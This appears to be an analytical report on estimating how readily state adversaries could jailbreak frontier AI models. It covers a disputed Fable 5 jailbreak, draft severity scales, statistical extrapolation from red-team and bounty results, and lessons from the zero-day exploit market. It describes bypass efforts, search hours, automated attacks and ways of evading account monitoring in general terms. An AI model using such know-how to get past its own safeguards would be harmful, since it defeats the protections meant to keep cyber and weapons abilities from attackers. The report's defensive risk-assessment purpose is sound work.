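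Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request about this code but complied with another, of a kind that programmers make every day. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing whether the repairs worked. Moussouris thinks this was not a bypass and that any attempt to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

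Weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5's results when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only gotten Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that the company's safeguards block as a precaution.

On June 12, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had found a few minor, previously known flaws. Its June 30 post added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Between the two posts, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cited people familiar with Amazon's concerns as saying that this ability was central to them. A script that tests a repair may have to attempt the attack that the repair should stop, so a defender can correctly call it a test while an official correctly calls it an exploit. Anthropic's July list of what Fable 5 should block includes exploit development.

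The government made its case mostly through intermediaries. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order itself as a letter, in which he warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

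| Who | What they inferred from the finding | What the inference depends on |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Fable 5's safeguards could not keep Mythos's hacking abilities from adversaries | A technique that works on easy tasks also works on hard ones |
| Anthropic | The jailbreak was minor and gave attackers nothing new | Amazon's examples are a fair sample of what the technique can do |
| Moussouris | The model was working as intended | A request that defenders commonly make is not a bypass, whoever makes it |
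| Alex Stamos, organiser of an open letter by nearly 150 security leaders | The findings were not unique to Anthropic's models, and the order would hurt defenders | What technical staff involved in the dispute told Stamos |

The government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about whether the technique would generalise. Anthropic's comparison is convincing about the examples in Amazon's report. But known and planted flaws are a weak test of a very strong model, since many models can find them and the known ones may have been in their training data. A better test would apply the technique to difficult, unpublished flaws and see whether Fable 5 finds any that Kimi K2.7 misses. Anthropic reported that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which counts against the government's inference.

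Everyone involved also had interests at stake. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason to stay quiet, so its alarm was probably sincere. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing and had just lost its best product. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. The process did little to correct for these interests. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) criticized the lack of transparency.

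The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after what CyberScoop described as an agreement with the Commerce Department on new guardrails. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic admitted that the classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that this handicaps defenders, while adversaries had kept working with GPT-5.5 and other capable models.

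Amazon's finding should barely change a company's estimate of what states can do. A different claim from the same week would matter much more if true. According to Tom's Hardware, the news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos itself. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. A group with access to Mythos would have had the hacking abilities with fewer safeguards and would not have needed Amazon's technique.

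### Scales for severity

Sacks called the jailbreak serious and Anthropic called it minor, and the industry had no agreed scale to settle the matter. In July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
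- **Breadth** is how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone who knows the technique needs to mount an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but cannot lower it. They may raise it, for example, if no fix is available soon or if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

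Under the zero rule, a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell is CJS-0 today, though it would have ranked well above zero in December 2021. The model does the same thing in both cases, and the level falls only because the baseline moved. Severity scores therefore need a date, and companies need to revise them. Scores can also rise, for instance when an old jailbreak turns out to work on a new and much more capable model.

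The baseline also depends on the attacker. Anthropic measures capability gain against widely available tools and asks whether the output helps experts or only novices. An intelligence service also has private tools, so a jailbreak that helps a criminal a lot may help the service only a little. On the other hand, Anthropic's draft lowers the score if an expert has to sort good outputs from bad, which is less of an obstacle for a service with many experts.

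CNAS had proposed four axes of its own in June, as a guide for government responses. The two schemes overlap, but the properties they measure matter to different degrees when the attacker is a state:

| Property | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Importance for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ability gained | Capability gain | Unlocks | High, measured against the state's own tools |
| Range of requests | Breadth | Universality | High for a long campaign |
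| Length of task on which it works | No separate axis | Depth | High |
| Skill needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion | Low, since a state can train people |
| Who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Low, since one capable team is enough |

The most useful addition is depth, meaning how long a jailbreak keeps working. CNAS distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that last through a longer conversation or a long stretch of agentic work. A hacking campaign needs one that lasts through agentic work. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce a jailbreak and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry, before they rate it. Had agencies done this in June, officials would have had Anthropic's comparison, or a better one, before the order went out.

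The industry has kept working on a common scale. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. The proposed rating covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

### Techniques held in confidence

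In the draft, a discoverability score of zero covers two very different cases: jailbreaks that take months of specialist work to find, and jailbreaks that a trusted reporter has kept secret. The work is an obstacle for everyone, although a state has the resources to do it. Secrecy only stops others from learning the technique from that reporter, and they could still find it themselves. If a skilled team needed six hours to find a jailbreak, another skilled team could plausibly find it too, even if the first keeps quiet, as sometimes happens with software flaws.

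The rule suits its main purpose of deciding what to fix first. A jailbreak that thousands of people can copy today is more urgent than one that a single researcher has reported privately. Discoverability is also only one of four scores, so a confidential jailbreak can still rank high on the other three. But a company could mistake the zero for an estimate of who knows the technique. If it holds ten confidential reports, and a particular state has an independent 10% chance of having found each jailbreak, there is a 65% chance that the state has found at least one, even though all ten score zero for discoverability.

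A confidential finding can also become public quickly. Amazon was the sort of finder a company would trust, yet its finding was shared with officials in a private call on Thursday evening and Anthropic published a summary on Friday. Many finders are under non-disclosure agreements, but these don't stop foreign intelligence services from looking for the same weakness.

A company can avoid the problem by keeping two separate entries for each technique. The first would give the hours and level of skill the finder needed, which stay the same whether or not the finder discloses the technique. The second would list who is known to have it, with a date. When assessing a state adversary, the company should rely on the first entry and assume that the state may already have any jailbreak that a small team found in a few days.

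## Extrapolating from a small red team to a large one

If two or three testers break a model in an afternoon, a company can be fairly confident that a larger state team could break it too. The inference is harder when the testers need weeks or fail, because the company then has to know how much work went into the published result and how quickly more work would improve it. Cryptographers have made similar calculations about code-breaking for decades, but jailbreakers have published far fewer figures to base them on.

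### How long published attacks took

The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also includes the fortyfold rise that Davies described, from ten minutes to over seven hours. The two models compared came out six months apart, and the testers asked both for help with biological misuse.

The comparison is imperfect because the testers did different work on the two models. They applied an already public vulnerability to the older model but had to develop a jailbreak from scratch for the newer one. Ten minutes is roughly how long an attack takes a team that already has a jailbreak. A state with a suitable private jailbreak might also have needed only ten minutes for the newer model.

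The effort has not kept rising at that pace everywhere. In April 2026, AISI took only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, whereas another fortyfold increase would have meant about 280 hours for a model released six months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic exchanges. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final setup because of a configuration problem in the version it received. A company therefore can't apply the fortyfold trend to every kind of misuse. The six-hour result doesn't show that defences got worse, because cyber safeguards are harder to build than biological ones.

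Anthropic's January 2026 test had a mixed result, though outsiders often cite it as a failed attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company offered up to $35,000 to people who could get a protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak had to answer all eight, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody managed this in an estimated 1,736 hours. After 30 hours of work, however, one participant found an attack that answered at least six of the eight, which would be enough for a state that needed only those answers.

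There is less evidence for the newest models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model. Anthropic reported that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. That doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, and a company would need to know how many hours of testing the finding was based on before extrapolating from it.

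### Whose hours the figures count

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and one reason is that the published hours count different things.

| Result | Reported effort | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, older model, biology | 10 minutes | An expert's time, using a public attack |
| AISI, newer model, biology | Over 7 hours | Expert time, developing a new attack |
| Cunningham and colleagues, no universal jailbreak | 1,736 hours | All participants together, estimated from usage logs |
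| Cunningham and colleagues, partial jailbreak | 30 hours | The successful participant's own time |
| AISI's attack on GPT-5.5, reported by OpenAI | 6 hours | "Expert red-teaming" by an unstated number of people |
| AISI's attack on Fable 5, reported by CNAS | Hours, then days | Unclear |

If five people worked together for six hours on GPT-5.5, the jailbreak took 30 person-hours. Anthropic estimated the 1,736 person-hours by dividing usage logs into five-minute blocks, which probably misses time participants spent thinking or reading away from the model. The participants made 198,000 attempts, an average of one every 32 seconds, so many of them must have used scripts.

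The time a successful attacker reports can also be far below the total effort behind a discovery. In an earlier round of Anthropic's programme, against an older set of classifiers, participants sent 695,000 queries and found four universal jailbreaks. The finders reported an average of 27 hours each. If participants sent queries at the same pace as in the January test, they spent about 6,100 hours in total, or about 1,500 per jailbreak. Most of those hours came from people who found nothing. The 27-hour average leaves them out, so it doesn't show that any competent person could find a jailbreak in that time.

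Unreported failures matter a great deal for hobbyists' results, since hobbyists who spend a month on a model without success rarely post about it. This matters less for AISI, which has broken every system it tried.

### A constant rate of discovery

The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that discoveries arrive at a constant rate of r per expert-hour, like calls to a switchboard. In H hours, a team then expects to make rH discoveries, and its chance of making at least one is:

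1 − exp(−rH)

Under this assumption, only total hours matter, so ten people working for a week are as good as one person working for ten weeks.

Suppose a single tester worked the six hours on GPT-5.5. The obvious estimate of r is one discovery per six hours, or 0.17 per hour, but the tester may have been lucky. To allow for luck, a company can use the 95% lower limit on r, which is the rate at which a discovery within six hours would have had only a 5% chance. Setting 1 − exp(−6r) equal to 0.05 gives r = 0.0085 per hour, or about one discovery per 117 hours.

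Ten people working 40 hours each put in 400 hours. Even at the lower limit, their chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak is 1 − exp(−0.0085 × 400), or about 97%. If five testers had worked on GPT-5.5 together, the lower limit would be a fifth as high and the chance would fall to about 50%. But a state could raise it back to 97% by assigning the same ten people for five weeks.

A quick success is therefore strong evidence that a larger team would also succeed, provided that the team is as skilled as the testers and has the same access. The calculation applies only to the safeguards that AISI attacked, not to those OpenAI installed afterwards.

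### What a failed search shows

A failed search gives an upper limit on r. At a rate of r per hour, the chance of finding nothing in 1,700 hours is exp(−1,700r), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/1,700, or 0.0018 per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n failed tries.

A state team of twenty people working for a year would put in about 40,000 hours. At the upper limit on r, they would expect to find 40,000 × 3/1,700, or about 70, universal jailbreaks. The lower limit is zero, so Anthropic's test, taken alone, is also compatible with the team finding none.

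The figure of 70 discoveries is the highest number consistent with the evidence. A company shouldn't use it as a forecast, because the failed search doesn't show that the state would succeed, only that the company can't rule it out.

To show with 95% confidence that the 20-person team has less than a 10% chance of success, testers would have to search for about 1.1 million hours without success. That is roughly 570 person-years, over 650 times as long as Anthropic's test. In general, testers have to search without success for about 28 times as long as the adversary would in order to rule out more than a 10% chance of success. No company will run a test that long to rule out a state's success, but the January test is still quite informative about small attackers. Dividing its 1,700 hours by 28 gives about 60, so someone with the skills of a typical participant has at most a 10% chance of finding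 a universal jailbreak in 60 hours.

How much the failure should change a company's mind depends on what the company believed beforehand. Suppose an analyst thinks r is equally likely to be one per 1,000 hours or one per 100,000. Before the test, the analyst would put the 20-person team's chance of success at 66%. Finding nothing in 1,700 hours is much less likely at the higher rate, so the analyst now gives that rate only a 16% probability, and the team's chance drops to 43%. The test was worth running, but most of that 43% comes from the analyst's starting assumptions.

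The January result is fairly weak evidence that the new classifiers stop more universal jailbreaks than the old ones did. At the earlier round's rate of four per 695,000 queries, participants would have found about 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none. Cunningham and colleagues therefore rely mainly on attacks that answer at least six questions. Participants found 13 of these in the earlier round and only one in January, when the old rate would have produced nearly four. That is better evidence of progress, although the company had also changed the rewards and half the questions.

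Testers found one partial jailbreak in 1,736 hours. By the method used for GPT-5.5, this means that a 20-person team with equal skills and access has at least a 69% chance of finding one in a year. The published test is therefore more useful for estimating the chance of finding partial jailbreaks than universal ones.

FAR.AI's minimum cost of $14,200 for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol also comes from the rule of three. FAR.AI's testers tried a set of attacks, found none that worked, and calculated the lowest cost per discovery consistent with that result. If they had tried ten times as many attacks and still found none, the minimum would have been about ten times as high. It therefore depends on how much FAR.AI searched as well as how strong the models are. The testers reported the same minimum for the biological safeguards of Grok 4.5, which was otherwise the easiest of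 the four models to break. An OC4 operation's $10 million budget is about 700 times this minimum.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* tested a random sample of 1,000 from more than 100 million possible combinations of known attack techniques. If none of the 1,000 works, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work, or 300,000 out of 100 million. On the two models with enough successes to check, the automatic scoring also missed about 24% of the answers that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks.

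A better reason to expect a skilled state team to succeed is that AISI has broken the safeguards of every system on which it tested them. By December 2025, it had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems, though it may not have tested the safeguards of all of them. The 95% lower limit on its chance of breaking the next similar system is 74% if it tested ten and 90% if it tested 30. A company whose own red team has found nothing should give AISI's record more weight than its own team's failure, unless it has a specific reason to think its safeguards are unlike all the others.

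### Unequal skill

No single value of r fits both main results. AISI's success implies a rate of at least 0.0085 per hour, while Anthropic's test implies a rate of at most 0.0018, almost five times lower. The two efforts differed in models, fields of misuse, methods and people, all of which affect the rate.

Who does the red-teaming may matter most. Before the January test, Anthropic ran another round against an intermediate version of its classifiers. Participants sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers from outside the bounty programme then attacked the same version and found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This result, which Cunningham and colleagues report only in a footnote, is the most direct evidence that a large search can miss jailbreaks that a few more skilled people will find.

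The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives a rough measure of what skill adds. In July 2026, FAR.AI's software combined publicly known techniques in 1,000 random ways and in 500 ways that a single experienced red-teamer had specified.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
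| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert had only half as many tries, so the totals understate the difference. Per combination, the expert succeeded 12 times as often as random selection on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The expert's skill did not help on the two stronger models. The expert succeeded mostly in the subject areas where random combinations also did well, so the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which a skilled team would try.

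A state team could be more or less skilled than the red team. Suppose that only a tenth of the January hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak. Then only 170 hours of the search were useful, and the upper limit for a team made up entirely of such people is ten times as high. But AISI's testers are among the most experienced in the world, and a state team might be far less productive. If it were a hundred times less productive than AISI's lower limit, it would need 40,000 hours to reach the 97% chance that AISI's equals would reach in 400. A state could pay for that many hours, but they wouldn't help if its team were made up of people who could never find a jailbreak.

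### Repeated ideas and diminishing returns

Twenty people do not have twenty times as many ideas as one person. They have read the same papers and will try many of the same things. FAR.AI faced a similar problem with its successful attacks, since ten variations on one technique reveal only one weakness. It corrected for this with a formula for the effective number of independent attacks. When n attacks count equally and each pair overlaps by a fraction ρ, the formula becomes:

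n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The same formula can be applied to people instead of attacks to estimate roughly how much a larger team adds. If any two members share 30% of their ideas (ρ = 0.3), a team of 20 covers about as much ground as three independent people. A team of 100 covers little more, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3. This estimate is too low for a well-run team, whose leader would assign different approaches to different people. It is quite realistic for a bounty programme in which strangers work separately, and for secret services whose teams don't know about each other.

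Diminishing returns have a similar effect over time, because attackers try the most promising ideas first and later ones are less likely to succeed. One way to model this is to let the expected number of discoveries grow with the square root of the hours worked, so that four times the hours yields only twice as many discoveries. The square root is a guess, because nobody has published enough search times to fit a curve.

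Returns can also increase, because a team that invents a new method may find in hours what it had missed for months. Davies has observed that attackers develop more sophisticated systems every time defenders make progress. Defenders' mistakes can also increase returns. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in the surrounding software can create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are. A state that keeps trying may notice such a bug before the company does, but a short test by outsiders will usually miss it.

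### Bans, new safeguards and automation

Anthropic gave its participants free access under a special model name, and they lost no accounts for their attempts, whereas a state has to buy access and hide what it is doing. OpenAI sends accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to automated review, and sometimes to human reviewers, who may restrict or ban them. The company can also see what the attacker tried and can fix the weakness before the attacker finishes.

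If each account is banned after ten hours of attacks, a 40,000-hour search uses up 4,000 accounts. Gleave thinks bans are weak at present because resellers sell replacements cheaply. Anthropic has barred people in China from creating accounts, but everyone Gleave knows there has one. He proposes a minimum deposit, which would raise the cost of each new account without requiring proof of identity. A $100 deposit would add $400,000 to the cost of 4,000 accounts, which would stop a hobbyist but is only 4% of an OC4 budget.

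The model and its safeguards will also change during a state team's year-long search. If the company replaces its safeguards every three months, a team of 20 people has 10,000 hours for each version. What they learn from one version will often help with the next, but a jailbreak that takes 15,000 hours to find may be obsolete before they find it.

Automation makes the number of people on a red team a weaker predictor of its results, because expert hours no longer measure all the effort behind an attack found with a method such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Companies also automate their searches. If the chips behind OpenAI's 700,000-hour search rent for $2 an hour, that search cost about $1.4 million, which a state could easily afford. But an automated search needs many queries, and while OpenAI could query its own model as often as it liked, a state would have to send every query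 through accounts that OpenAI watches. The scarce resource for a state may therefore be unnoticed queries, and a company that extrapolates from an automated attack should count those as well as hours.

### The effect on the estimate

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The middle column starts from AISI's six-hour success and gives the lowest plausible chance that a state team finds a universal jailbreak in 400 hours. The right column starts from the 1,700 fruitless hours and gives the largest plausible number of discoveries in 40,000 hours.

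| Assumption | Minimum chance in 400 hours | Maximum expected discoveries in 40,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, equal skill, one AISI tester | 97% | 70 |
| Five AISI testers worked together | 50% | No change |
| The state's people are a tenth as productive | 29% | 7 |
| Twenty people share 30% of their ideas | 40% | 11 |
| Discoveries grow with the square root of hours | 34% | 15 |
| New safeguards every three months | No change | 18 |

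The percentages in the middle column are for an effort that is tiny by a state's standards, and they seem sensitive to the assumptions. With 40,000 hours on the same safeguards, the team has at least a 98% chance of finding a jailbreak under each of these assumptions. A company that learns of a six-hour jailbreak can therefore conclude that a determined state could have found one too, even if the company doubts the details of the model.

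The right-hand column stays uninformative even if the state's people are a tenth as productive, share 30% of their ideas and have only three months before the safeguards change. Together, these handicaps reduce the maximum to about 0.26 expected discoveries, which is still a 23% chance of at least one. A company can't lower this maximum much by paying for more of the usual red-teaming. It would do better to hire the few people with the highest rate of discovery, and to publish how many took part, how long each worked and how many found nothing.

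The company can also reduce the hours the state has. Monitoring that detects attackers early and safeguards that change often would make existing tests more meaningful, because 1,700 hours of testing without a success support a claim about an attacker who gets 60. To use this argument, the company would have to show that a state cannot get more than about 60 hours of undetected work against any one version, and that the state's people are no better than the testers. It can test the first claim by having a red team try to avoid detection, using accounts that the monitoring staff do not know about.

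## Learning from the trade in software flaws

A state gains little from finding a jailbreak if someone else reports it a week later and the company fixes it. To judge what a state holds in secret, a company needs to know how long jailbreaks stay secret and how often two parties independently find the same one (a collision). Nobody has published either figure for jailbreaks. Researchers have published both for zero-days, because software makers log reported flaws and at least one private seller of exploits has given access to its records.

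### How governments came to buy zero-days

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something its maker did not intend, such as running an attacker's program. People began developing exploits for profit in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. Early developers looked for flaws in almost anything and usually stopped once they had shown that an attack was possible. Buyers later demanded exploits that work reliably on many versions of a product. Some buyers ask for an exploit for a particular program, while others name an organisation they want to break into and leave the method to the seller.

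Brokers once handled much of this trade. By 2017 developers with good connections preferred to sell directly to customers, partly because of bad experiences with brokers. One team told RAND that brokers had resold its exploits to several parties. "There is no money or future in being a broker," a former broker said. Some developers lease their exploits instead of selling them, typically to one customer for about two years. Buyers generally insist on exclusivity, although sellers have little control over what a customer does with an exploit.

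The market RAND described was small. About two dozen companies were thought to sell to the United States and its allies, and their number was falling. Estimates of how many people worldwide could write top-quality exploits ranged from 300 to 3,000. RAND cited a press report that the US government spent $25 million on exploits in 2013.

### What prices show

The best-known public prices for zero-days came from Zerodium, which bought them and sold them to governments and corporations. In 2015 it advertised a $1 million reward for a way to break into iPhones remotely, and it later published a list of what it would pay for attacks on other products. Outsiders could infer from the list which products its customers probably most wanted to attack, but not how many exploits Zerodium bought, what it actually paid or what its customers paid.

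People in the trade gave RAND conflicting accounts of how the list compared with real prices. One firm said it charged three to five times as much. Others said that developers and brokers often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might print them, in order to push the market up. RAND's interviews and sources suggest the following ranges:

| What the buyer gets | Typical price |
|---|---|
| A flaw reported through a bug bounty platform | $300 to $650 on average |
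| An exploit for Adobe Flash on the criminal market | $30,000 to $50,000 |
| Most exploits on the government market | $50,000 to $100,000, sometimes up to $300,000 |
| The technique the FBI used to unlock an iPhone in 2016 | About $1 million, reportedly |

Government prices exceed bounties partly because governments buy a finished tool, whereas a bounty hunter usually just reports a flaw. But labour explains only some of the price. RAND assumed a developer earning $150,000 a year, plus 40% for the employer's other costs, who took about 21 working days to find a flaw and 16 to build the exploit. That labour came to roughly $30,000, though the true cost is higher because the figure leaves out equipment and failed searches. Most government prices are two to three times that figure, and the FBI, which badly wanted to unlock one particular phone, paid over 30 times that figure. RAND attributes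 most of the price to scarcity and to the exploit's value to the buyer.

Exploit prices can also fall while the targeted product remains just as important. In May 2020 Zerodium announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two to three months because it had received too many, though intelligence services presumably wanted to read iPhones as much as before.

An exploit's price is a poor measure of how difficult the attack is, but it shows what a buyer needed to spend. If a seller accepts $100,000 for an exploit, any state the seller will deal with can buy it for that amount, even if its own staff could never have built it. An unclaimed reward shows much less. Nobody won the full $35,000 that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak, but this doesn't show that finding one costs more than $35,000, because someone who had one might have preferred to keep it or sell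 it elsewhere.

### One private stock of exploits

RAND's study is the most detailed public account of a private stock of zero-days. An anonymous research group, which RAND calls BUSBY, gave RAND information on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. RAND considers these exploits fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

Three analysts spent a week going through the group's records. They counted the day BUSBY found a flaw as its birth and the day an outsider made it public as its death. To find the deaths, they searched databases, mailing lists and other websites for 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. They counted a flaw as dead even if someone had mentioned it only as an ordinary bug, without realising it was a security problem.

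About 40% of the flaws were dead, including eight that BUSBY had disclosed itself. Another 38% were alive. The rest had an uncertain status or had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons. RAND then calculated several figures that are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean life | 6.9 years | Average time until an outsider makes the flaw public |
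| Median life | 5.07 years | Time by which half the flaws are public |
| Shortest-lived quarter | Up to 1.5 years | Time by which a quarter are public |
| Longest-lived quarter | At least 9.5 years | Time after which a quarter are still secret |
| Yearly collision rate | 5.76% | Share of the whole stock that becomes public in a typical year |
| Time to build an exploit | 22 days | Median time from finding a flaw to having a reliable exploit |

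RAND estimated the life spans from the 127 exploits for which it had enough information. Many of them were still secret when the study ended, so RAND extrapolated to get the mean. It assumed that a flaw faces the same risk of exposure every year. At a rate of 0.145 a year, the mean life is 1/0.145, or 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8 years.

The yearly collision rate, the share of flaws that become public each year, is only 5.76%, which seems to imply a longer mean life of about 17 years. The two figures differ because RAND calculated the collision rate on a larger stock, which included flaws in abandoned products, flaws that had vanished in rewritten code and flaws of uncertain status. RAND also took the median of the yearly rates, so a few years with many deaths hardly affect it. Among the 127 exploits in the life-span analysis, 26 died within a year of their discovery.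 A company estimating the chance that a newly found flaw will become public within a year should therefore use a figure nearer 20% than 6%.

RAND's 90-day figure, 0.87%, is even more misleading when quoted alone. Shorter periods are more likely to pass without anyone exposing a flaw, which pulls the median down. The median is zero for 30-day periods, while the collision rate over the whole 14 years was about 40%. Citing a collision rate without its period can therefore make collisions look rare or common.

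The 22 days do not include the search for the flaw, which people in the trade said usually takes between two weeks and three months. BUSBY built 71% of its exploits within a month of finding the flaw, but one took 955 days. Developers sometimes set a flaw aside until a customer wanted it or until another bug that blocked the attack was gone, so the longest times do not represent continuous work.

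All of this data comes from BUSBY, the only one of several groups that supplied any when RAND asked. BUSBY held back an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. Most of those were probably still secret, so flaws may last somewhat longer than RAND calculated. But RAND could seldom test whether an exploit still worked, so it would have counted a flaw as still usable if the software's maker had quietly fixed it. RAND found no type of flaw or software for which flaws lasted significantly longer, but so few flaws in the data had been disclosed or fixed that it could easily have missed a real difference.

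Nine of the exploits relied on flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders. Seven of the nine died, on average in less than a year and a half. The sample is too small to prove anything, but a flaw that someone has already offered for sale may well be known to more people.

### The dispute over rediscovery

A few months after RAND's study, a Harvard team reported that people rediscover flaws much more often than RAND had found. The first version of their paper put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*.

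Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two different parties had reported the same flaw to a software maker. Before the end of July, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in the paper. The team had trusted the labels in the database for Google's Chrome browser, where some of the "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing system finding the same flaw twice, or from one person reporting it twice. In October the team published a revision, based on 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity:

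| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues also withdrew the July abstract's suggestion that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They had calculated that figure by combining their rediscovery rates with an outside estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency (NSA) held. They dropped the calculation in the revision because no public research shows how the flaws that governments keep differ from others.

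Even the corrected rates for the three large products are two to four times RAND's 5.76%, and the gap is much wider over 90 days. Much of the gap comes from which flaws the two teams counted. Experts had chosen BUSBY's flaws as worth turning into exploits, while the Harvard sample included many that may not be exploitable. Severe flaws seem to be rediscovered less often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told the Harvard team that its clients received duplicate reports for 16.9% of flaws in the most serious category and 28.1% in the next one.

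The timing also differs. The Harvard team counted duplicates from the first report of a flaw until the maker published a fix, since few people report a flaw that is already public. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. People often search the same code at the same time because of a new tool or a recent discovery, and RAND's interviewees described researchers converging on any newly published flaw. BUSBY's flaws, by contrast, had often existed for years in code that few others were examining.

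The Harvard figures probably miss some collisions too. Two parties found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

Both sets of figures can therefore be right. A company should expect collision rates near Harvard's for shallow flaws in popular products and nearer RAND's for flaws that took unusual skill to find.

The disagreement mattered because US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. Herr told CyberScoop that with rediscovery rates so high, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more aggressively. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* inferred from RAND's data that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. RAND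 wrote that the small overlap might mean that flaws are plentiful, in which case fixing one protects users only a little, or that they are very hard to find.

### What a rival service might find in secret

Neither study measured how often states secretly find the same flaws as others, which is what a company worried about states most wants to know. Both counted a collision only when the other finder told someone. If a Russian service had found one of BUSBY's flaws and told no one, RAND would have recorded the flaw as alive.

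RAND acknowledged this and could not say whether the error makes the estimate too high or too low. Two intelligence services may find the same flaws more often than a service and a bounty hunter do, because they want to attack the same products and use similar methods. They may also do so less often, because a service with a few working exploits for a product has little reason to look for more. The public rate is a lower bound on the share of flaws in a stock that other people know, since secret discoveries can only add to the public ones.

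### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

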